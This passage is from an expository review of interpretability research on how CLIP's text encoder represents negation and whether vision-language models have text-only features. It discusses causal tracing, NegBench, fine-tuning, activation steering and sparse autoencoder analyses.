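Only attention can move information from "no" to the full stop, so the team looked for heads that attend to "no" more than to "some" in the matching sentence. For each head, they took the largest difference over all positions and averaged it over the items. About 8% of the heads scored above 0.1, most of them in early layers. Head 2 in layer 4, the layer where the tracing effect moves, scored highest, at 0.38 with negation in the foil and 0.39 with negation in the caption. In that head, most of the additional attention to "no" came from the full stop.

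The pattern largely held on a more varied set of 554 sentences from another dataset, CANNOT, where the same head scored 0.21 and a head in layer 2 scored highest at 0.26. However, these scores measure only where heads attend, and the team did not ablate the heads to see what happens without them. The scores were also about the same for items that CLIP got right and wrong, so they don't explain its mistakes.

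Some of those mistakes may be due to the images. CLIP was more accurate when the object was larger ($r = 0.32$), and its accuracy rose to 85% once the team excluded images in which the object filled less than a tenth of the picture.

### From layers and heads to neurons

None of these results concerns a single neuron. Causal tracing replaced everything at one position and layer at once, and the attention scores describe heads. The study therefore shows where in the model negation has an effect, but that effect could come from one neuron, several hundred neurons or attention alone.

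The procedure would also work on a single hidden unit of an MLP. A researcher could insert only that unit's activation from the negated sentence, at "no" in layers 1 to 3 and at the full stop or end-of-text token from layer 4 onwards. A large effect at "no" would not be enough to show that the neuron encodes negation, because it might only detect the word. A neuron for negation should also respond to "without", "nobody" and "isn't", and it should not stay active through the rest of "perfume no. 5", where "no." means "number".

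Quantmeyer and colleagues note that their dataset is small and that they inserted activations at only one place at a time, which can miss effects that depend on several places together. They had no comparable results for other tasks, so it is hard to judge whether this much localisation is unusual. They also note that researchers developed causal tracing for things language models do reliably. CLIP often fails at negation, and the method can't trace an effect that is missing, so the study doesn't explain why CLIP succeeds on some items and fails on others.

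### How much reaches the caption's vector

A different method also points to layer 4. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues took 4,000 MSCOCO captions and had a language model negate them in varied wording. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations at the end-of-text token to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones. In three CLIP models, its accuracy was at least 99% at layer 4, and it was higher in middle layers than in early or late ones.

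So the hidden activations encode whether a caption is negated, but this result doesn't show that they encode what it negates. The classifier would give "a dog but no cat" and "a cat but no dog" the same label, and an encoder that only detected words such as "no" and "without" might score nearly as well. Training a classifier to name the absent animal would be a harder test.

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) put each object's name into 24 affirmative and 24 negated caption templates and plotted the final text vectors along the directions in which they varied most. CLIP's affirmative and negated captions overlapped, while those of a text-only sentence encoder formed separate groups. The researchers concluded that CLIP doesn't seem to distinguish the two. But such a plot hides any difference that is small compared with the rest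 of the variation, even a very regular one.

In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) subtracted CLIP ViT-B/32's vector for "X" from its vector for "not X" for different objects. The differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.62. When the team used them to rank images, an image without the object ranked above an image with it about 70% of the time. Some information about negation therefore reaches the output.

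Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, asked how much of a caption could be recovered from its vector alone. They trained a large language model, T5, to reconstruct web captions from their vectors, then counted its exact matches on new captions.

| Caption type | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP with a RoBERTa text encoder |
|---|---|---|
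| "a cat" | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| "an orange cat" | 38.2% | 17.0% |
| "a cat that is not orange" | 18.0% | 43.8% |
| "a cat yawning" | 15.4% | 30.0% |
| "a cat that is not yawning" | 6.8% | 58.4% |

Kamath and colleagues attribute the low scores for negation to information lost in the text encoder, and the higher scores in the last column to RoBERTa's earlier training on text, where negation is more common. The comparison between encoders is useful, but the individual scores are hard to interpret. Judged by exact match, CLIP would seem to represent "a cat" worse than "a cat that is not orange". They explain that the decoder tends to add details to short captions, such as a hand holding the animal. A failed reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the vector lacks the information.

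The study's findings on word order and relations are better supported, because the team also tested some of these captions with images. Across the vision-language models, the decoder recovered 34% of captions such as "a cat and a dog", where order matters little, and 15.8% of captions such as "a cat chasing a dog", where it matters more. On a separate set of image pairs with contrasting captions, when the decoder got at least one caption wrong, CLIP ViT-L/14 failed to match both captions to the right images 96% of the time. When the decoder got both right, CLIP still failed 59% of the time. The team concludes that a caption must be recoverable for a model to match it correctly, but that recoverability isn't sufficient. The image pairs include no negation, so this conclusion applies to negation only by analogy.

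### Why matching goes wrong anyway

Alhamoud and colleagues built NegBench, a negation benchmark with 79,000 examples. In its multiple-choice task, a model picks one of four descriptions of an image. On pictures from the VOC2007 dataset, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer was an affirmative sentence, but 3% of the time when it was a negation such as "This image does not include a cat". Guessing would give 25%, so CLIP's errors were systematic. Most models often chose a sentence that denied something visible. For a picture of a dog, a model that ignores "not" would prefer "This image does not include a dog", because it mentions a dog. Larger CLIP models and SigLIP did no better on the task overall.

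Alshehri and colleagues found that CLIP ranked images almost identically for the queries "a X" and "no X", with a rank correlation of 0.94 across objects. For "no X", an image without the object ranked above an image with it in only 11.2% of comparisons. CLIP detects objects well, and "no X" worked almost exactly like a request for the object.

To reconcile this with the signal in the output vector, the team split a query's vector into two parts:

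$$t = t_{\text{span}} + t_{\perp}$$

The first part lies along the vector for the object's name, and the second is everything at right angles to it, including most of what "no" contributes. An image's score is the sum of its similarities to the two parts. These invented scores for "no dog" show how the second part can be right and still lose:

| | Dog part | Remainder | Total | Total with remainder × 4 |
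|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Photo of a beach | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The remainder favours the beach, but the dog part outweighs it. Amplifying the remainder in CLIP's real vectors raised the share of correct comparisons from 12% to about 66%. This didn't work for "neither A nor B", where the remainder itself favoured images that contained the objects.

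Alshehri and colleagues blame the dot product more than the encoders. This is persuasive for "a cat and a dog", where the right score depends on the weaker of the two matches, which a sum of similarities can't capture. It is less persuasive for single negation, because if the text encoder produced a vector for "no dog" that pointed away from dogs, the same dot product would rank dog photos last. One can equally say that CLIP's text encoder represents negation in a direction that has too little effect on similarity to images.

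A text-side neuron could therefore respond perfectly to negation and change the caption's vector, yet ablating it might hardly alter which images match the caption. The experiment should measure both the change in the vector and the change in which images match.

### Retraining on negated captions

Alhamoud and colleagues suspected that the training data were the cause, so they used a language model and an object detector to add negated captions to CC12M, a collection of about ten million web images. They fine-tuned CLIP on two versions, NegCap with the negated captions and NegFull with multiple-choice questions as well. The table shows results on MSCOCO. Its two search columns show how often the right image was among the top five.

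| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary search | Search with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| CC12M, original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| NegCap | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| NegFull | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Fine-tuning on the original captions accounts for 6.5 of the 9.8 points that NegCap gains on negated searches, so most of that improvement has little to do with negation. The multiple-choice gains are more specific to negation, but NegFull was trained on questions in much the same form. When Alshehri and colleagues gave that model the plain query "no X", it ranked an image without the object above one with it in only 12.7% of comparisons. The best of the five fine-tuned models they tested reached 19.0%.

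Search results are also a poor measure of how well a model handles negation. Sammani and colleagues point out that many images may satisfy a negated query while the benchmark accepts only one, so they had a generative vision-language model judge each result instead. For the original CLIP, 47.2% of top results fitted the query apart from its negation, and 40.3% also lacked the excluded object. The second figure is weak evidence that CLIP handles negation, because most images lack any given object and a model that ignored "no" would often return images without it by chance.

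Fine-tuning can also damage the text encoder. ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on templated negations, gives nearly all negated captions the same vector whatever they negate, so it represents the word "no" at the expense of the noun. *SpaceVLM* (2025) warns that a text encoder fine-tuned on particular datasets may do worse on other negation tasks.

*Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) fine-tuned one layer of CLIP ViT-B/32's text encoder at a time, together with the final projection. Fine-tuning an early layer improved the model's handling of negation much more than fine-tuning a late one. This fits the tracing results, and the paper suggests that early layers are better at working out which word a negation applies to. But a change in an early layer also passes through more of the network, so training early layers might be more effective even if they had no special role in negation.

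### Repairs without retraining

Sammani and colleagues tested whether the direction their classifier found could improve matching. For negated queries, they shifted the activations $h$ at the end-of-text token towards that direction $w$ (scaled to length one) in every layer of the text encoder:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,w$$

With $\alpha = 0.13$, the share of 900 simple queries with a correct top result rose from 44.9% to 54.3%. A model that Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned on negated captions reached 53.1%, though it scored slightly higher than this method when either of two smaller models judged the results. On unusual scenes, such as a giraffe indoors, the rate rose from 60% to 80%, but that test had only ten queries.

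This is the best evidence that hidden information about negation can affect matching, because changing activations inside the text encoder improved the results. How the change works is less clear. The added direction is the same whether the query excludes a fridge or a cashier, so any object-specific effect must come from how the encoder combines it with the rest of the caption. Repeating the experiment with random directions of the same length would show how much of the gain depends on negation.

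Other repairs do not change the text encoder's activations. *Not Just What's There* (2026) adds modules to a frozen CLIP that lower an image's score when the image matches the negated concept. Alshehri and colleagues handle negation outside CLIP. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model, splits "an umbrella and no person" into two concepts and marks the second as absent. CLIP estimates how strongly each concept appears in the image, as a number $p$ between 0 and 1. A formula then replaces $p$ with $1-p$ for the absent concept and combines the two values. The method uses the result to correct CLIP's ordinary score.

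This correction raised CLIP's accuracy on the team's own test of "and", "or" and "not" from 58.3% to 85.5%, and SigLIP 2's from 65.0% to 90.7%. CLIP's gains were largest for objects that it detects reliably. The result confirms that CLIP can recognise the objects, but it is not evidence that the text encoder handles negation, because the correction uses CLIP's scores for "umbrella" and "person" and relies on another model for the "no".

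## Features that respond to text but not to images

Studies of negation start from a known concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help find concepts that researchers did not specify in advance. If researchers train one SAE on the final vectors of both images and captions, each feature could be active for either kind of input. Features active only for captions seem natural candidates for concepts that no picture shows.

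Sorting features by whether they respond to text or images makes sense only in the shared embedding space, because a text-side neuron never receives an image. All 24,576 neurons in ViT-B/32's text encoder respond to text and not to images, whatever they encode. Most of the evidence below therefore concerns SAE features or coordinates of the output vector, not neurons.

### Two ways to score a feature

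Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, compare a feature's average activation over images with its average over captions. With $z_i$ the activation of feature $i$,

$$\mathrm{ModalityScore}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{captions}}[z_i]}$$

A feature scores 1 if it is active only for images, 0 if it is active only for captions, and 0.5 if it is equally active for both.

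Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, use a "modality dominance score". It takes the image's share within each of $M$ matching pairs first, and averages afterwards:

$$R(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}|}{|z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}|+|z^{(d)}_{\text{txt},i}|}$$

The order of averaging matters. Here are invented activations of one feature for three pairs:

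| Matching pair | Image | Caption | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday party | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Street | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Beach | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.133 | 1.0 | 0.667 |

The modality score is 0.133/1.133, or 0.12, which makes this a text feature, but the modality dominance score is 0.67, which leans towards images. The scores differ because the modality score gives more weight to strong activations, while the dominance score counts every pair equally. The dominance score is also undefined for a pair in which the feature is inactive for both image and caption, as a sparse feature usually is, so it is better suited to coordinates of the output vector, which are rarely exactly zero.

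Neither measure shows whether a feature means the same thing in both modalities. For example, a feature that is equally active for pictures of dogs and for captions about rain has a modality score of 0.5.

### The text-dominant coordinates of Yan and colleagues

Yan and colleagues mainly scored the coordinates of CLIP's output vector, which they call features or neurons, using about 15,000 image-caption pairs from the web dataset CC3M. They call a coordinate text-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation below the average, image-dominant if it is more than one above, and cross-modal otherwise.

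For a CLIP ViT-H/14 model trained on the public LAION-2B data, the paper lists 554 text-dominant coordinates (54%), 426 image-dominant ones (42%) and 44 cross-modal ones (4%), but elsewhere it calls the cross-modal coordinates the majority. The counts are also inconsistent with the stated definition. If 554 coordinates lay more than one standard deviation below the average and only 44 lay in the middle, the other 426 would have to average about 1.2 standard deviations above it to balance them. The average squared deviation would then be at least 1.14 times the variance, but the two are equal by definition. The table presumably uses other cut-offs, so its percentages are a poor guide to how much of CLIP's output is text-dominant.

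The team checked its classes by setting coordinates to zero and training classifiers on the rest. Accuracy at classifying texts fell from 71.3% to 68.3% without the text-dominant coordinates, and to 69.3% without an equal number of random ones. For images, it fell from 77.6% to 75.0% without the image-dominant coordinates, and to 75.7% without random ones. As expected, removing the dominant coordinates lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, but by one percentage point at most.

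For examples, Yan and colleagues picked two text-dominant coordinates at random and looked at the texts and images with the highest values. The top texts for coordinate 34 were about couples cuddling, embracing and hugging, and most of its top images contained red. Coordinate 242 had high values for strongly emotional language, including "never", "terrifying" and exclamation marks, while its top images showed no clear pattern. The team concludes that text-dominant coordinates capture abstract concepts such as feelings and atmosphere. (The paper describes its models inconsistently. Its other examples include coordinates 647 and 667, so they can't come from ViT-B/32, whose output has only 512.)

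Coordinate 242 may be the closest published match to a unit for punctuation and emotional language. But it is an output coordinate, not a text-side neuron, and its top texts don't show whether it responds to exclamation marks or emotional wording. Two examples out of 554 are also very few, and a hug is easy to photograph.

Two of the paper's other experiments suggest that text-dominant coordinates carry quite concrete information. In one, the team gave Stable Diffusion 2 the prompt "Please draw an animal" and blended selected coordinates from a picture of a horse into the prompt's representation. Blending in the text-dominant coordinates made the generated animal look more like a horse, while blending in the image-dominant ones transferred details such as the background. In the other, which used SAE features, the team found that among descriptions of men, those with the largest share of text-dominant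 features tended to contain "player", "football" and "basketball".

The team also measured how similar the top texts for each coordinate were to one another. In plain CLIP, the top texts of text-dominant coordinates were slightly less coherent than those of image-dominant coordinates, the opposite of what one would expect from the labels. With an SAE added, the text-dominant features had the more coherent top texts. Knowing that a raw coordinate of CLIP's output is text-dominant therefore reveals little about its meaning.

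### Features that belong to one modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on output vectors from three contrastive models (CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2) and one non-contrastive model (AIMv2), using 600,000 vectors from MSCOCO. In each model, most features had modality scores close to 0 or 1, meaning they were active almost entirely for one modality. The pattern was even stronger when the team weighted each feature by its "energy", or average activation. Nearly all the energy was in features active for only one modality.

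The team then tested how much such features depend on the training run by training five SAEs on SigLIP 2, each with 4,096 features and a different random starting point. In a typical run, 512 features accounted for about 99% of the energy. When the team matched features across runs as closely as possible, their average similarity was only 0.16 overall, but 0.92 for the 512 most energetic. Rare features could be coherent, such as one for yaks, but different runs did not reliably produce the same ones.

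Features for abstract concepts such as irony or complaint would probably be rare in MSCOCO, so a single SAE would be weak evidence for or against them. The share of text-only features in an SAE also depends partly on the mix of images and captions the researcher chooses for training. When the team varied this mix from five images per caption to five captions per image, the number of text and image features shifted accordingly, although the most energetic features stayed much the same.

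If image features and text features hardly overlap, it isn't obvious how the model matches images with captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that pairs of features do the work, and measure this with a "bridge score":

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{caption}}\big]\;(D_i\cdot D_j)$$

The average runs over matching pairs, and $D_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The score is high if feature $i$ is active for images whose captions activate feature $j$, and the two features point in similar directions. In CLIP, a text feature for "banana" has bridges to several image features for bananas. Bananas are visible objects, so a text-only feature need not stand for a non-visual concept.

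### How the modality gap produces text-only features

CLIP's image vectors and caption vectors lie in separate regions of the shared embedding space. Because of this separation, called the modality gap, two unrelated captions usually have more similar vectors than a caption and an image do. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that a linear classifier can separate the two groups perfectly. Researchers have attributed the gap to each encoder's tendency to produce vectors within a narrow cone, to the dynamics of contrastive training, and to mismatched pairs in the data.

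A feature may therefore be active only for captions simply because caption vectors lie in a different region from image vectors. Suppose an SAE feature for birthdays adds three numbers (all invented): 0.5 if the input is about a birthday, an offset that depends on the modality, and a constant of −0.4. A ReLU then sets negative sums to zero.

| Input | Birthday | Offset | Constant | Sum | Activation |
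|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday caption | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Birthday photo | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Other caption | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Other photo | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

The feature is active only for birthday captions, so its modality score is 0. Yet before the ReLU, birthday photos score 0.5 higher than other photos, the same difference as between birthday captions and other captions. The feature therefore distinguishes birthdays equally well in both modalities, but its output is zero for all photos because their scores fall below the ReLU's threshold.

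Papadimitriou and colleagues call this the "SAE projection effect" and have some evidence for it. They used each feature's direction to classify vectors as images or captions. If text-only features mainly marked an input as text, their directions should separate the two groups well. Many did, especially those with high energy. But a substantial number did little better than chance, particularly in CLIP and AIMv2, even though most features were active for only one modality.

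The gap also distorts Yan and colleagues' measure. Suppose a coordinate is about 0.5 for every caption and 0.1 for every image. Its score is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, which makes it lean strongly towards text, but it carries no information about any caption's content. The formula also ignores signs, so a coordinate that is 0.3 for every caption and −0.3 for every image scores 0.5. It would count as balanced even though it separates the two modalities perfectly.

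Yan and colleagues see modality gaps as useful because some properties, such as linguistic tone, belong to only one modality. This is reasonable, since captions do contain information that images lack, but finding that information requires first separating it from the constant offset between image and caption vectors. Subtracting the average image vector from all image vectors and the average caption vector from all caption vectors would remove the offset. Dhimoïla and colleagues warn that the offset explains most of the gap but not the whole difference between the two distributions, so some features might remain text-only for reasons that have little to do with their meaning.

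### Whether the split comes from CLIP or from the SAE

In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) call a set of sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions a "split dictionary" if images and captions never share an active feature. They prove that if such a dictionary can reproduce the vectors of matching images and captions, and the vectors in each pair are reasonably similar, then another dictionary exists in which every pair shares an active feature. They conclude that the split arises partly because SAE training rewards only accurate reconstruction.

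The theorem shows that a split is avoidable, but not that the alternative is interpretable. For $n$ pairs, the new dictionary has $n$ additional directions, so it could in principle give every pair its own direction, and a direction used by only one image and its caption isn't a concept in any useful sense.

The practical half of the paper is more informative on this point. Kaushik and colleagues give images and captions separate offsets, randomly mask parts of the training data, and add a penalty on the activations $z$ of an image and $w$ of its caption:

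$$\mathcal{L}_{gs}(z,w)=\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

If the image activates only feature 1 and the caption only feature 2, both with strength 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If both activate only feature 1 with the same strength, the penalty is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so training favours shared features. On CLIP, an SAE trained with this penalty learned more features that are active for both images and text than a standard SAE did.

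Other changes to the method have similar results. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares SAEs on the same four models that Papadimitriou and colleagues used. Standard SAEs again split by modality, but an SAE that selects features one at a time, each fitting what the earlier ones left unexplained, found more shared features. In the paper's illustration, a picture of a zebra and the text "a zebra in the savannah" may first activate separate features and then converge on shared ones. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into CLIP's own training instead of adding an SAE afterwards, and reports that most of the resulting features are active for both images and text. Because this changes the model itself, the result doesn't show how the original CLIP arranges its concepts.

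In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) designed a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to reconstruct CLIP's vectors accurately while keeping most features inactive. During training, the SAE reconstructs each vector several times, using the strongest 1, 2, 4, 8 and more features, and adds up the errors. The first few features therefore have to capture the broad content, and later ones add detail. The researchers identified over 120 named concepts in CLIP ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16, and report verifying them across both images and text.

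This seems to conflict with the finding that nearly all features belong to one modality, but the two studies selected features differently. Papadimitriou and colleagues sorted every feature, whereas Zaigrajew and colleagues counted only those whose names they could verify, out of at least 4,096. The SAE used by Zaigrajew and colleagues is also less sparse. About 80% of its features are inactive for a given input, which would leave about 1,200 active in the smallest version for ViT-L/14. With so many active, an image and its caption are more likely to share some.

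Zaigrajew and colleagues name each feature by comparing its direction with CLIP's vectors for the words in a fixed vocabulary, which limits what they can find. A feature for rows of exclamation marks would be named after some word in that vocabulary or get no name.

Dhimoïla and colleagues disagree with Papadimitriou and colleagues more directly. They start from the assumption that a concept that images and text truly share should have the same average squared activation in both. They add a small term to the SAE's training loss:

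$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\frac{\beta}{b}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(Z_{\text{img}}Z_{\text{txt}}^{T}\big)$$

Each row of $Z_{\text{img}}$ holds the activations for one image, scaled to length one, and the same row of $Z_{\text{txt}}$ holds those for its caption. The trace adds up the similarities of the $b$ matching pairs in a batch, so the term encourages each image and its caption to activate the same features. The weight $\beta$ is only about 0.0001.

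The team used this SAE to examine six contrastive models, including two sizes of CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. It reports that features active for both modalities carry all the information that matches images with captions, while features active for only one modality account for the whole modality gap. Removing the one-modality features closed the gap without harming performance. On this account, matching doesn't require links between separate text and image features.

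The added term pushes training towards this result, so the team tested the method on artificial data with known features. When shared features had different directions in the two modalities, the new SAE did no better or worse than a standard one, which suggests that it doesn't produce shared features regardless of the data. When the directions were the same, it recovered 52% of the features' usage patterns, compared with 29% for the standard SAE. It still missed almost half of the patterns in this artificial data, so it may also misclassify many features in CLIP.

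Which account is right depends on whether a shared concept has one direction or two. *Cross-Modal Redundancy* assumes one, which makes a common feature possible. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) holds that there are two. If "birthday" has two directions, a text-only birthday feature describes CLIP correctly and is not a failure of the SAE. It would still have a visual counterpart, the image feature with the other direction.

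### From text-only to non-visual

Dhimoïla and colleagues distinguish *unimodal* features, which are active for only one modality, from *modality-specific* features, which carry information found only in that modality. A feature can be unimodal without being modality-specific. Their example of modality-specific information is the presence of cropping artefacts in an image. An example for captions might be that a sentence is a complaint, if complaints don't accompany any particular kind of picture.

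One can test for this without looking at whether images activate the feature. In an SAE's reconstruction, a feature with activation $z_k$ and direction $D_k$ adds $z_kD_k$ to the caption's vector. Ignoring the rescaling to length one, it changes the caption's similarity to an image $x$ by

$$z_k\,(D_k\cdot x)$$

Suppose a text-only feature has an activation of 2 for a caption. If $D_k\cdot x$ is 0.06 for party photos and 0.01 for other photos, the feature raises the caption's similarity to party photos by 0.12 and to other photos by 0.02. This makes party photos easier to retrieve with the caption, so the feature has a visual counterpart in the statistical sense, even though no image activates it. If $D_k\cdot x$ is instead 0.03 for every photo, all similarities rise by 0.06 and the ranking of the photos does not change.

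A feature of the second kind could still be part of the constant offset between captions and images. A researcher can rule this out by checking that its activation differs systematically between captions, for example between complaints and praise. A feature that passes both tests would be a much better candidate for a concept without a visual counterpart than one with only a modality score of 0. None of these studies appears to have applied the two tests together.

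If removing unimodal features does no harm, as claimed, many of them might pass the first test. Those with the highest energy would probably fail the second, because Dhimoïla and colleagues found that a few of them act as fixed offsets for their modality. The remaining text-only features seem the most promising place to look for tone, phrasing and punctuation.

Even then, a search of the output vector may miss concepts that exist only in the hidden layers.

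### An SAE inside the text encoder

In one SAE study that did use the hidden layers, *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), Tian and colleagues trained an SAE on activations inside an image generator's text encoder. They wanted to stop the generator from producing certain content, such as a celebrity's likeness, an artist's style or explicit images, while leaving other images unchanged.

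The sparse autoencoder expresses a concept in the prompt as a combination of features. The method finds the features specific to the unwanted concept and permanently switches them off. The same features also indicate whether a prompt contains the concept, so the method can leave other prompts alone.

This is causal evidence about what happens inside a text encoder, because changing the features changes the picture. It suggests that the encoder's hidden activations contain fairly separate parts for particular people and styles. But the team erased only concepts that have a visible form. The study did not survey the encoder's features more broadly, and it offers no evidence about features for punctuation or mood.

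SAE features inside the encoder are not neurons either, but researchers could work out each neuron's share in a feature. If the SAE takes the vectors that pass between layers as its input, and $w_k$ is the row of its encoder matrix for feature $k$, then neuron $n$ in an earlier layer directly adds

$$a_n\,(w_k\cdot v_n)$$

to the feature's value before the ReLU, where $a_n$ is the neuron's activation at that position and $v_n$ is the vector it adds. Suppose a feature for annoyed captions has a value of 1.5 at the end-of-text token of "ugh, finally". If one neuron has an activation of 2 and $w_k\cdot v_n$ is 0.6, it supplies 1.2 of that value. If the largest share of any neuron is 0.02, the feature exists but no single neuron stands for annoyance. Running this calculation for a few hundred features would be a fairly cheap way to find out whether the text encoder tends to give abstract concepts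 neurons of their own.

### Text-only units in generative models

In generative vision-language models, a single neuron can meaningfully be called text-only, because the same neuron processes both text and images and could respond to either. LLaVA, for example, converts an image into visual tokens, which its language model processes together with the text.

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* sorted neurons in LLaVA 1.5 by comparing each neuron's activations at visual tokens and at text tokens. It found neurons that respond only to visual information, only to text, or to both. One text neuron responds to the first word of sentences. Nothing in a picture corresponds to the start of a sentence, so this neuron is more plausibly non-visual than one for hugs or bananas.

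In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) sorted features by modality in a later model, LLaVA-NeXT-8B, using the first 5,000 of the 131,072 features of an SAE trained on layer 24. For each feature, a larger model, LLaVA-72B, separately described the five images and the five texts with the highest average activation, if it could find a common theme. The team counted a feature as multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough according to both CLIP and a second contrastive model, ALIGN. Otherwise, they assigned the feature to the modality whose description fitted its examples better.

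Of the features that received a description, 2,291 were textual (79%), 470 visual (16%) and 132 multimodal (5%). The multimodal count depends heavily on the similarity threshold. Only 249 features had descriptions for both modalities, and 132 of them counted as multimodal at the chosen threshold of 0.8. The number would be 223 at 0.7 and 23 at 0.9.

Lanza and colleagues class a feature they label "Black and white photography" as textual, although that style is plainly visible in images. They base the textual class on descriptions rather than a comparison of activations, so a feature may count as textual because LLaVA-72B found no common theme in its images. The small share of multimodal features agrees with what Papadimitriou and colleagues found in contrastive models and with the counts that Yan and colleagues list for CLIP. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the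 three studies examined different units and defined "multimodal" differently.

LLaVA's results are also a poor guide to CLIP because the two models learned language differently. LLaVA starts with a language model already trained to predict the next word from large amounts of text alone, while the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP had no text-only stage. Detecting the start of a sentence, grammar, tone and the difference between a question and a statement all help predict the next word, so LLaVA's language model could have developed neurons for them before it received any images. Later training with images may leave many of those neurons in place.

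A neuron that marks the first word would also be less useful in CLIP. Most captions are a single phrase whose first word comes right after the start marker, so its position already identifies it. A neuron that detects the beginnings of sentences, rather than just the second position in the input, would also have to respond to "two" in "a quiet beach. two dogs run". Contrastive models whose text encoder began as a language model, such as the CLIP version with RoBERTa, lie somewhere between CLIP and LLaVA. Neurons that respond to purely textual properties may be easier to find in these models than in OpenAI's CLIP, though they would be evidence of what contrastive training preserves rather than what it creates.
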